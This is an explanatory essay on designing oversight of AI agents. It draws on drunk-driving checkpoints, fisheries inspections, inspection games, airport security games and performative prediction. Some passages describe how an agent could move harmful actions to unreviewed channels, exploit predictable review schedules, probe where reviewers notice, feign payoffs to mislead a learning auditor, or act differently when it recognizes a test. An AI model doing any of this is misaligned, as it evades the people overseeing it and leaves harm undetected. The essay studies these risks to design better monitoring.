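The accident figures suggest that the rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan reduced drunk driving and the fixed ones did not, but an overseer who saw only the inspectors' own findings might have concluded the opposite. The number of drunk drivers caught per night at the fixed checkpoints fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, compared with an average of about 1.3. At the rotating checkpoints, it hardly changed.

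The drunk drivers also didn't simply move to the second-best road. Just after the campaign, the police held one more checkpoint on that road near many of the stations, including those that had run no campaign. It caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated than where there had been none. Where all earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, it caught 32% fewer, although that average was not statistically significant on its own. Banerjee and colleagues' explanation is that drivers who met the police on the best road assumed the second-best was also risky, and some turned to the third-best, where they expected fewer checks. An overseer therefore can't predict where harm will move just from which unwatched place is most convenient.

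In Chile, inspections alone reduced open sales of hake by 17.8 points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign. When the researchers counted all hake for sale, open or hidden, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer significant. Counting only easily visible violations would have made the inspections look more effective than they were.

### The Lucas critique

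In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy can break down when the policy changes, because people take the policy into account in their decisions. A standard example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If a government permanently raised inflation to lower unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment would return to its old level.

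The same problem arises in the running example. Suppose one agent has fixed habits, while another moves its harmful actions to wherever there are no reviews. A random 20% review covers both writes and edits, so both agents could produce 20 harmful writes and 4 harmful edits a day. Their logs would look the same however long that policy ran. Once reviewers check only the writes, they miss 4 harmful actions a day from the first agent and 24 from the second, which moves all of its harmful actions to edits. A simulator can therefore fit the old logs perfectly and still be wrong about how the agent responds to a policy change, which determines which policy is better. The data that would reveal this error don't exist until someone changes the policy.

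Small, brief changes are safer to forecast than large or lasting ones. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes a common way to forecast the effects of interest rates, which treats every departure from the central bank's usual behavior as a surprise. The Lucas critique applies to this method when the departures are large or long, because people would eventually notice that the surprises follow a pattern. Its defenders consider it reasonable for modest changes over short periods. By the same reasoning, an overseer could put some trust in old logs when moving a few reviews for a week, but much less when permanently ending all reviews of edits.

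Kitagawa and Martinalli also discuss newer methods that withstand the critique in a large class of linear models. These methods require evidence on how people responded to several kinds of policy change, including announcements about future policy. So forecasting is still possible despite the critique, but the data must include changes in policy, not just a long record of one policy.

Another answer is to model the reasons for people's behavior instead of the behavior itself. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which each driver decides every night whether to drive drunk and on which road. Drivers weigh the benefit against the risk of meeting the police, and they update their beliefs about that risk from what they see on the road. The researchers then searched the model for the best way to use 20 checkpoints per station within 120 days.

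| Drivers' beliefs when the campaign starts | Best length | Checkpoints on the main road | Predicted fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated from the trial | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Correct about how the police run campaigns | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

The two plans are almost opposites, although the drivers' preferences are the same in both. In the trial, drivers expected campaigns to be short and the third road to be fairly safe, so the police needed a long campaign on all three roads to change their minds. Drivers who already know how campaigns work only need to find out that one has begun. If the police repeated the first plan for years, drivers would gradually learn what to expect and lose the beliefs that made that plan the best one.

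Such a model can be wrong too. Banerjee and colleagues had no data from outside the campaign to test it on, and they could estimate drivers' aversion to checkpoints only very roughly. In their simulation of the trial, fixed checkpoints significantly reduced night accidents, but in the real trial they did not. The contrast between the two plans is therefore more useful than the exact numbers of days and checkpoints.

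### How much inspection is enough

Economists study these decisions with the inspection game. One party decides whether to violate a rule, and an inspector decides whether to check. Suppose a violation gains *g* if nobody inspects and costs *L* if an inspector catches it. Complying is worth 0. If the probability of an inspection is *p*, violating is worth

(1 − p) · g − p · L

on average. This is zero or less, so that violating does not pay, when

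p ≥ g / (g + L).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write the same condition differently. In their model, a vendor who is caught keeps the gain but pays a fine, so the threshold is the gain divided by the fine. With a gain of 1 and a fine of 5, a caught vendor has a net loss of 4, and the threshold is again 20%.

When the inspection rate is near the threshold, a small error in the simulator can make the policy fail. If *g* is really 1.5, the threshold is 1.5/5.5, or about 27%. At an inspection rate of 20%, a violation then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4. Because this is positive, the inspections deter no violations. The overseer could have guarded against this error by inspecting 30% of the time.

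The drop is less sudden when the inspector faces many parties with different gains. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2, inspecting 20% of the time deters the half whose gain is below 1, and inspecting 27% of the time deters about three quarters. An overseer of many different agents could therefore expect their behavior to change gradually, while an overseer of thousands of copies of one model might see them all change at once.

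The threshold applies to the probability of inspection that a party faces when it could violate, not to the average over the year. Suppose inspectors come every fifth day and everyone knows it. The average rate is still 20%, but a violation is certain to lose the party 4 on an inspection day and gain it 1 on any other day. The party therefore complies on one day in five and violates on the other four. The table compares this schedule with random inspections at a rate just above 20%.

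| Inspections | Gain from a violation | Violations in 100 days | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known days | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Random | 1.5 | 100 | about 20 |
| Known days | 1.5 | 80 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the inspectors find no violations, although one policy prevents all of them and the other prevents only a fifth. An audit measures violations properly only if the audited party cannot anticipate it.

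The last two rows show that when the random rate is below the threshold, the known schedule leads to fewer violations, because it ensures compliance on the inspection days. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove a similar result for two markets. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the inspection probabilities in the two markets can add up to only 30%. Splitting them evenly gives 15% in each market and deters nobody in the long run, while concentrating them in one market ensures compliance there. Once the probabilities can add up to 40%, an even split deters violations in both. Randomizing works better only when the inspectors have enough capacity, but it still has the advantage that its failure is visible, since every inspection in the third row finds a violation.

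Lowering *g* is an alternative to inspecting more. In the example, halving the gain from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to about 11%. The Chilean trial included an information campaign that made illegal hake less profitable by asking shoppers to respect the ban. The campaign alone reduced hake sales by 13.1 points, about the same as inspections alone, though this estimate was also uncertain. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign. An overseer of AI agents could try to reduce an agent's gain from breaking a rule by making the permitted way of finishing a task easier.

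### The paradox of penalties

A larger penalty also lowers the threshold. With *g* = 1, the threshold falls from 20% to 10% when *L* rises from 4 to 9. Whether this reduces violations depends on how the inspector decides when to inspect.

Suppose each inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation is worth 10. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 10%. If violations are rarer, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, which makes violations attractive again. If they are more common, the inspector checks more often, which makes violations unprofitable. Neither side wants to change only when the violation rate is 10% and the inspection rate is *g*/(*g* + *L*).

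A higher penalty lowers the equilibrium inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged, a result known as the paradox of penalties. Raising *L* from 4 to 9 makes people comply more at first. Inspectors then find fewer violations, so they inspect less, until violating is as attractive as it was before. At the new equilibrium, the inspection rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, and the violation rate is still 10%. Reducing violations in this game requires changing the inspector's incentives. If an inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate falls to 5%.

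Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that chooses which answers to check. At the balance point, the share of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the share of answers audited depends on the solver's rewards. They add that two models learning by trial and error generally won't settle at this point. Auditing and misbehavior could instead keep rising and falling in turn.

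The paradox depends on the inspector being free to stop inspecting when it is no longer worthwhile. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor who commits in advance to how often it will check each kind of claim. The claims come from applicants for benefits or credit, who then respond in whichever way is worst for the auditor. Das and colleagues prove that under such a commitment, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. In the example, an inspector committed to a rate slightly above 20% deters all violations when *L* is 4, and could still do so with half as many inspections when *L* is 9.

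An overseer of AI agents can make such a commitment by having software select actions for review at a fixed rate. Keeping to it may be harder, because a team that has found nothing for months will be under pressure to move its reviewers elsewhere. Following the other policies considered so far would often mean doing this. Reviews that find no harm are wasted in a simulator with fixed behavior, but in the inspection game they may be preventing the harm.

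Commitment does not solve the problem if violators can adapt after being caught. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a monitoring technology and a firm that can pay to change a violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. If the regulator invests enough, the firm stops after the first detection. Below that level, better monitoring can produce more cases for human reviewers without reducing total harm, because the firm keeps changing its conduct. When reviewers have little time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. This is a theoretical result about firms, and Jin and colleagues have not tested it on data.

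### What a penalty means for an AI

An AI agent pays no fines, so *L* has to come from something else. The simplest response to a violation is to block it. If the agent loses nothing when an attempt is blocked, *L* is 0 and the threshold is *g*/*g*, or 100%. Blocking prevents the harm from every violation that reviewers catch, but it gives the agent no reason to stop trying unless they check every action. If a blocked attempt also delays the agent's task, the agent loses a little. With *g* = 1 and *L* = 0.25, the threshold is 80%.

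A developer can also use audit results in training, which is what Agarwal and colleagues mean by a penalty. When an audit finds a bad answer, the developer adjusts the model to make such answers less likely. The model doesn't have to understand or fear the penalty. Suppose that during training the model gets 1 more unit of reward for violating a rule than for complying if nobody audits the answer, and 4 less if somebody does. If 20% of answers are audited at random, violating and complying get the same average reward. Training then tends to make violations more common if the audit rate is lower and less common if it is higher. The threshold is the same as for a calculating offender, but it applies to the audit rate during training. Raising the rate only after release has no such effect unless training continues.

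Restricting a model's access or withdrawing it from use could be a penalty in a third sense, but it would deter only a model that anticipates the penalty and cares about it. None of the papers on incentives and audits discussed here tested this.

Agarwal and colleagues tested training with an auditor. The solver, a small coding model called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could write a program or decline to answer. The auditor, a second model, could write a test meant to expose a mistake in the program or let the program pass. Both models' rewards depended on whether the program was correct and whether the auditor objected. The researchers compared fixed rewards with a controller that tried eight sets of rewards during training and increasingly chose those that led to better results.

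With the adaptive rewards, the share of responses that contained a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with a solver trained alone, it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave a wrong program on 57%, compared with 84% for one of the solvers trained with fixed rewards, but it declined far more often and solved fewer tasks.

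These results show that the choice of rewards can change how readily a model guesses, though each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about inspection schedules. The violations were wrong programs, which the model may have written without any sign that they were wrong, and the main comparison was between ways of setting rewards, not between audit rates or between predictable and random audits. For AI models, the paradox of penalties and the threshold for deterrence still rest on mathematical models, and the evidence that predictable inspections work badly comes from people.

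### How much an agent responds

People respond to an inspection schedule only if they know it, remember it and have something to gain, and the same is true of AI agents. An agent may not know which actions reviewers check, and it can't learn the pattern from experience if it forgets each task and developers don't train it further on reviewed runs. An agent that gains nothing from a violation has no use for the schedule. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, but that alone doesn't show that they would learn a review schedule or act on it.

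Even people vary in how much they respond to a known schedule. Every polluter in Zou's study could look up the calendar, but the average gap was only 1.6%. In Chile, vendors kept selling more hake when inspectors always visited their market on the same weekday than when the same number of visits was spread over different markets and days. The difference was 9 points in the second half of the month. The inspectors chose which market to visit, so this comparison isn't random, but it suggests that many vendors had noticed the pattern within weeks.

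In the running example, if 7% of the harmful writes moved to the edits, reviewing every write would miss 5.4 harmful actions a day, while random review would miss 19.2. An overseer who switched to random review because of such a small response would therefore miss many more harmful actions. Reviewing every write would do worse than random review only if more than 76% of the harmful writes moved. The 7% is only an illustration, because the pollution gap doesn't measure how many harmful actions would move.

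An overseer of AI agents has an advantage over the EPA, which needed a satellite to see what happened on unmonitored days. If the overseer records every action, people can later examine a random sample of those that nobody reviewed at the time. In the running example, a sample of 3,000 edits would contain one or two harmful ones if behavior had not changed, and about five if half of the harmful writes had moved. This check works only if reviewers can recognize the harm afterwards. A rise in harmful edits wouldn't prove that the new policy caused it, because the agent's tasks might have changed at the same time.

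An overseer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning groups of agents to policies, as the researchers did with police stations in Rajasthan and groups of vendors in Chile. This would take considerable effort, since even 83 inspected circuits and about 900 shopping visits were too few to settle whether inspectors in Chile should come once or twice a week.

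## Security patrols planned against a model of the attacker

The inspection game shows how often to check a single target. A police force with many targets must also divide its patrols among them, and an attacker who watches the patrols can pick the least protected target. In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began planning patrols with ARMOR, a program that takes such attackers into account. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR randomizes the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols through the terminals. The program uses security information from the airport's own experts (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009), and the police can adjust its schedules.

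Attacks on airports are so rare that counting them can't show whether these schedules work. The evidence comes instead from mathematics, experiments with people, and simulations.

### Committing to a random plan

ARMOR's schedules are solutions to a Stackelberg security game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which the defender chooses a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

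Suppose there are two targets and one guard. An attack on an unguarded target gains the attacker 4 at the first target and 1 at the second, and it costs the defender 2 at the first and 5 at the second. An attack on a guarded target gains and costs nothing. If the guard is at the first target with probability *x*, the expected results are:

| | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the first target | 4 · (1 − x) | 2 · (1 − x) |
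| Attack on the second target | x | 5 · x |

The defender should guard the first target as often as possible without driving the attacker to the second, where an attack does more damage. The attacker gains the same from either target when *x* = 0.8. If the attacker then chooses the first target, the defender loses 0.4 on average, and no other plan does better.

But at *x* = 0.8 the attacker gains 0.8 from either target. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender, which here is the first. If the second target is really worth 1.01 to the attacker instead of 1, the attacker will choose it, and the defender's expected loss rises from 0.4 to 4.

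Such ties are typical of optimal plans. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) explains that if the attacker clearly preferred one target, the defender could improve the plan by moving some protection there from the others. The best plan therefore tends to be one where a tiny error in the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoffs can change which target the attacker chooses. Like Doyle's controller, the plan is optimal for its model but has no safety margin.

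The defender can leave a margin for error with only a small increase in expected loss. Guarding the first target 75% of the time raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.5, and the attacker will still choose the first target unless the second is worth more than 1/0.75, or 1.33. The plan therefore still works if the true value is up to 33% above the defender's estimate. Guarding the first target 70% of the time raises the loss to 0.6 and the margin to 71%.

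The attacker may not be able to observe the plan. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in games like the airport's, a plan that is optimal against an observant attacker is also an equilibrium plan against one who must choose without seeing it. In the example, the guard is still at the first target 80% of the time, but the attacker now chooses the second target two times in seven, and the defender loses 1.43 on average. So the defender is better off if the attacker can see the plan, as long as the plan has a margin. The proof assumes that the attacker picks one target, and the result can fail if the attacker can hit several at once.

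### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers may misjudge their chances or choose carelessly. Quantal response is a model of such behavior, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, the probability of an attack on that target is

qᵢ = exp(λ · Uᵢ) / Σ exp(λ · Uₖ),

where the sum runs over all targets. The number λ measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. With λ = 0, every target is equally likely. With λ = 1, a target worth one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and with a very large λ, the attacker almost always picks the best one.

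The best plan in the example against an attacker with λ = 1 guards the first target 47% of the time. A worst-case plan ignores the attacker's payoffs and guards the first target 29% of the time, so the defender's expected loss is 1.43 whichever target the attacker chooses. The table shows the defender's expected loss under each plan.

| Time spent guarding the first target | Rational attacker, payoffs as modeled | Rational attacker, second target worth 10% more | Quantal attacker, λ = 1 |
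|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 47% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 29% | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The 75% plan works well if the payoffs are slightly wrong but poorly if the attacker is erratic, because an erratic attacker would still choose the second target 44% of the time. A margin against one kind of error may therefore give little protection against another.

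### Experiments with people

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested these ideas with an online game based on the Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates to open, knowing the reward and penalty at each gate and the chance that one of three guards was there. They were paid 50 cents, plus or minus one cent for each point they won or lost. The researchers used seven sets of payoffs with ten defense plans for each, and at least 80 people played each combination.

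People in the main test made the choice a perfectly rational attacker would have made only about a third of the time. Plans based on quantal response gave the defender a significantly better average result than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and beat the worst-case plan in all seven. The worst-case plan usually kept the defender's worst result higher than the other plans did, as intended, but it protected gates that few people attacked.

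Some choices were hard to explain by the payoffs. In one game, about 10% of players opened a gate where they could win only 1 point but could lose 10. Two of the other plans allowed for small mistakes by the attacker but not for this mistake, and guarded that gate at most 5% of the time. They did poorly because the defender lost heavily when that gate was attacked.

A later robust method, MATCH, did better than these quantal plans without modeling how people choose. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss from it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by replacing the quantal model's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty. This is an odd way to value a gamble, because it does not multiply payoffs by their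 probabilities. But the new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51% of the test games, compared with 8% for the original model.

Nguyen and colleagues then used 22 sets of payoffs to compare plans based on the new model with plans from MATCH. The table shows the number of statistically significant differences in the defender's average result.

| Attackers | New model better | MATCH better | No clear difference |
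|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, model refitted | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 instead of 0.77. When one gate was worth a point more than another, the experts would choose it about 2.5 times as often as the other gate, and the workers 2.2 times as often. Against the experts, the new plans still did better than plans for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 cases, and significantly better in 19.

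The new model's advantage over MATCH was smaller against experts and in the larger game, where the researchers first used weights fitted to workers in the smaller game. Refitting the weights to 388 choices in the larger game restored most of the advantage. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned its main setting, the new model won only five comparisons and MATCH won three. Much of the new model's success therefore came from a better description of how people choose, which also helped MATCH, the robust method.

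The attacker model that predicts choices most accurately may not be the best one for planning. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compared two ways of fitting an attacker model to the same human data. The first fitted the model to predict attacks and then planned with it, while the second adjusted the model to directly improve the defender's result. The second gave better plans. Similarly, the controllers that Zhang and colleagues trained on the results of interventions did better than those trained to predict failure.

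These experiments are good evidence that people deviate from perfect rationality in ways a defender can use, but weaker evidence about real attackers, who have more at stake than a few cents and have to find out the guards' habits for themselves. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the players also didn't learn whether they had succeeded until all the games were over, so they could not adapt from one game to the next.

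### Planning for the wrong kind of attacker

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) used simulations to test what happens when the defender's model of the attacker is wrong. The defender hides decoys in a network of 8 or 16 devices, and the attacker picks one device to attack. The researchers made quantal plans for six values of λ between 0.5 and 50 and tested each plan against attackers with each of those values. Across four versions of the game, this gave 144 comparisons with the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

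The quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, even when its λ was a hundred times too high or too low, but the size of its advantage varied greatly. In one version with 16 devices, the advantage was at most 0.49 points on an expected loss of about 77. In another, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker would have lost 63 points if the attacker had been perfectly rational, but it lost about 80. A quantal plan for λ = 2 lost about 66 against the attacker it was designed for.

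The difference comes mainly from ties. If several targets are equally attractive, a quantal attacker picks each equally often, however high λ is. The defender's expected loss is then the average loss across the tied targets, not the smallest. In the two-target example, the 80% plan should lose 0.4 but loses 2.2, the average of 0.4 and 4. In the version with the small advantage, the two plans put almost the same number of decoys in the same places, so slight changes in the proportions avoided most of the problem.

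A tie is harmless if an attack harms the defender equally at every tied target. The tie under the random 20% review in the running example is harmless because the review covers writes and edits equally and misses the same number of harms whichever the agent picks. If the overseer considered a harmful write much worse than a harmful edit, the agent's choice would matter a lot.

Rahman and colleagues also tested attackers who don't follow quantal response. A single plan for λ = 2 beat the perfect-rationality plan against 12 of 18 attackers, including all those whose errors followed a bell curve. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who often or always picked the single best target, and about equally well against the other two. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picked whichever of the nearly tied targets hurt the defender most.

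The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other settings. These gains are hard to reconcile with the small differences in the main tests, and the researchers emphasize the consistency of the results rather than their size. The attackers were also invented, and they attacked only once and did not learn.

An attacker who chooses more rationally isn't always more dangerous. In the two-target example, the best plan loses 1 on average against an attacker who picks at random, 1.27 against one with λ = 1, and 0.76 against one with λ = 5. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their networks, where the most damaging attacker had a λ of 0.5. A somewhat erratic attacker still goes for valuable targets but is harder to steer toward a well-guarded one.

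### Refitting the model to new attacks

A defender can update the model as new attacks occur, but the attackers chose their targets partly in response to the patrols then in place. If the defender changes the patrols, the attacks may change too, which is the problem behind the Lucas critique.

In the worst case, the attacker adapts after every update, so the defender's model is always out of date. Suppose the overseer in the running example learns each evening where that day's 24 harmful actions were, and plans the next day's reviews to match. If reviewers check only writes, all the harms move to edits. The overseer then switches the reviews to edits, and the harms move back to writes. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly, yet the overseer misses all 24 harms every day, compared with 19.2 under the random review.

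Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the outcome they predict. For example, a bank may charge a customer more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments then make default more likely. They prove that repeated refitting settles down to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how strongly the slope of that error responds to changes in the data or the model. When the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

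Suppose the overseer forecasts the share of harmful actions that will be writes and gives writes that share of the reviews. If nobody reviewed writes, 90% of harmful actions would be writes. Every 10 percentage points of reviews given to writes shift 5 points of the harmful actions to edits, so ε is 0.5. A forecast of 90% then leads to a true share of 45%. If the overseer uses each true share as the next forecast, the share rises to 67.5%, falls to about 56%, and eventually settles at 60%, where the forecast is correct. If 12 points shifted instead of 5, ε would be 1.2, and the forecasts would swing between 90% and zero indefinitely.

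A stable forecast is accurate, but it may not lead to the best policy. With 60% of the reviews on writes, reviewers catch 60% of the harmful writes and 10% of the harmful edits, which is 40% of all harms. Putting 80% of the reviews on writes would catch 42.5% of all harms. But the overseer would not keep that policy, because only half the harms would then be writes, and the overseer would respond to the next forecast by reviewing fewer writes.

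Choosing the best policy for the latest data does not solve this problem. An overseer who did so would review every write. Even after many harms had moved, a write would still be more than twice as likely to be harmful as an edit, so the overseer would see no reason to change. This policy also catches only 40% of the harms.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together under certain conditions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that when policies unfold over many steps, repeated retraining can settle on a policy that falls short of the best by a fixed amount. Their method estimates how small changes in the policy would affect the result, including through the environment's reaction, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the result. It reaches the best policy if,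 among other things, the environment reacts smoothly and not too strongly. The overseer in the example could likewise try giving writes 70% or 80% of the reviews and count the harms caught.

Such trials take effort. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that anyone can check whether a model is stable by refitting it once, but knowing that it is the best model requires knowing how the environment would respond to every alternative.

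When the response is too strong for refitting to settle, randomizing among several models can help. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent proof that some mixture of models is approximately stable however strongly the data respond. In the running example, the overseer can create such a mixture by choosing at random each morning, with a 20% chance of reviewing only writes that day and an 80% chance of reviewing only edits. Every action then has a 20% chance of review, as under the random policy. If the agent cannot tell which kind of day it is, the overseer misses an average of 19.2 harms a day, compared with 24 under either rule alone.

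The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This may not hold for attackers who remember past patrols and keep learning, because they could respond differently the second time a defender uses the same plan.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

An attacker who knows that the defender learns from past attacks can choose attacks to shape what the defender learns. Suppose the defender in the two-target example has to infer the attacker's payoffs from the attacker's behavior. If the attacker acts as if both targets were worth 4, the defender will guard each half the time. The attacker can then attack the first target and gain 2 on average instead of 0.8, while the defender loses 1 instead of 0.4.

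To keep up this pretense, the attacker must sometimes choose the less rewarding target. If the defender tries guarding the first target 60% of the time, an attacker who valued both targets equally would choose the second. The real attacker must do the same, gaining 0.6 instead of 1.6. The deception is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker expects enough later attacks to make up for such losses.

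More data would not help the defender here, because every observation fits the false payoffs. This deception cannot affect the worst-case plan, which doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, but that plan loses 1.43, more than the deceived defender loses in this example. A defender could also limit how much the plan changes in response to new observations, or give more weight to evidence that the attacker cannot easily stage.

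### A proposal for auditing AI

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games to decide where to direct limited effort in auditing AI. In this proposal, the strategic parties are mainly the people and institutions around a model, not the model itself. The defenders are auditors, evaluators and companies that deploy AI. The attackers may be malicious users or people who supply bad training data, though an "attack" can also stand for the worst failure that could happen by accident.

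They suggest three uses:

- **Checking training data.** Developers often train models on people's judgments of which answer is better. Someone who wants to corrupt a model could submit false judgments, and according to research that Kim and colleagues cite, changing 1% to 5% of them can noticeably shift a model's answers. An auditor would recheck a random selection, with more checks where a false judgment would do more damage.
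- **Assigning evaluators.** Before a release, an organization has to divide human experts and weaker AI reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine.
- **Choosing models for tasks.** A company with several models would decide which one handles each kind of task, expecting failures and attacks where it uses the less reliable ones.

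Kim and colleagues present this as a research agenda and report no experiments. They note that airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used security games, and cite estimates that such work has saved the US government over $100 million. Those savings show that the method can be useful in practice, but not that it would work for AI audits.

The main difficulty is estimating the payoffs. To decide how often to recheck a judgment, an auditor needs to know how much harm the model would do if that judgment were false. Estimating that harm requires causal inference from noisy data, and the people who supply the judgments may be working together. Evaluators would have to account for rare, severe failures instead of average error rates, and there is little data on how real attackers behave. An AI system also has no fixed list of targets like the airport's eight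 terminals, and its weak points may change quickly.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will rarely know an audit plan in full. They argue that assuming full knowledge is cautious, since a plan that holds up when part of it leaks should also hold up in milder conditions. This is reasonable for plans with a margin for error, but a plan optimal against a fully informed, rational attacker may not have one. In the two-target example, the 80% plan loses 0.4 against such an attacker and 2.2 against an erratic one, who is in most respects a weaker opponent.

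### From human attackers to AI agents

The human experiments are most relevant to the part of the proposal that involves people, such as workers who submit false judgments. Even there, the fitted weights may not apply, because they differed between online workers and intelligence experts and between games with 8 and 24 targets.

If the AI agent is the strategic party, there is less reason to expect it to behave as people do. A capable model might calculate expected payoffs more accurately than people, or it might make mistakes that people would not. The fragility of ties is more likely to carry over because it doesn't depend on human psychology. It affects any plan that relies on an indifferent opponent choosing the option that suits the defender.

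An overseer can have the same AI model play a security game thousands of times at little expense, with different payoffs and guard probabilities, which is impossible with human attackers. This would give much better estimates of the model's choices than 27 experts can. But a model that recognizes the game as a test may choose differently than it would in real use, and the estimates may not hold for the next version.

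When many people make independent mistakes, their attacks are spread over several targets, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If 100 independent attackers each had a 44% chance of choosing the second target, about 44 would attack it. With 100 identical copies, either all or none might attack it. The average is the same, but the defender has to be ready for far more damage at once.

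An AI agent may also take thousands of actions, while the attacker in most of these studies chooses one target once. The agent could try small violations in several places, see where reviewers notice, and continue where they don't. The experiments and simulations that favored quantal plans did not include this kind of probing.

Finally, the agent may not have the payoffs the game assumes. An agent that causes harm only through honest mistakes does not choose where to cause it, so planning against an imagined attacker would move reviews away from the actual errors. Before fitting a model of an agent's aims, an overseer should therefore test whether changing where reviews happen changes where the harmful actions occur.
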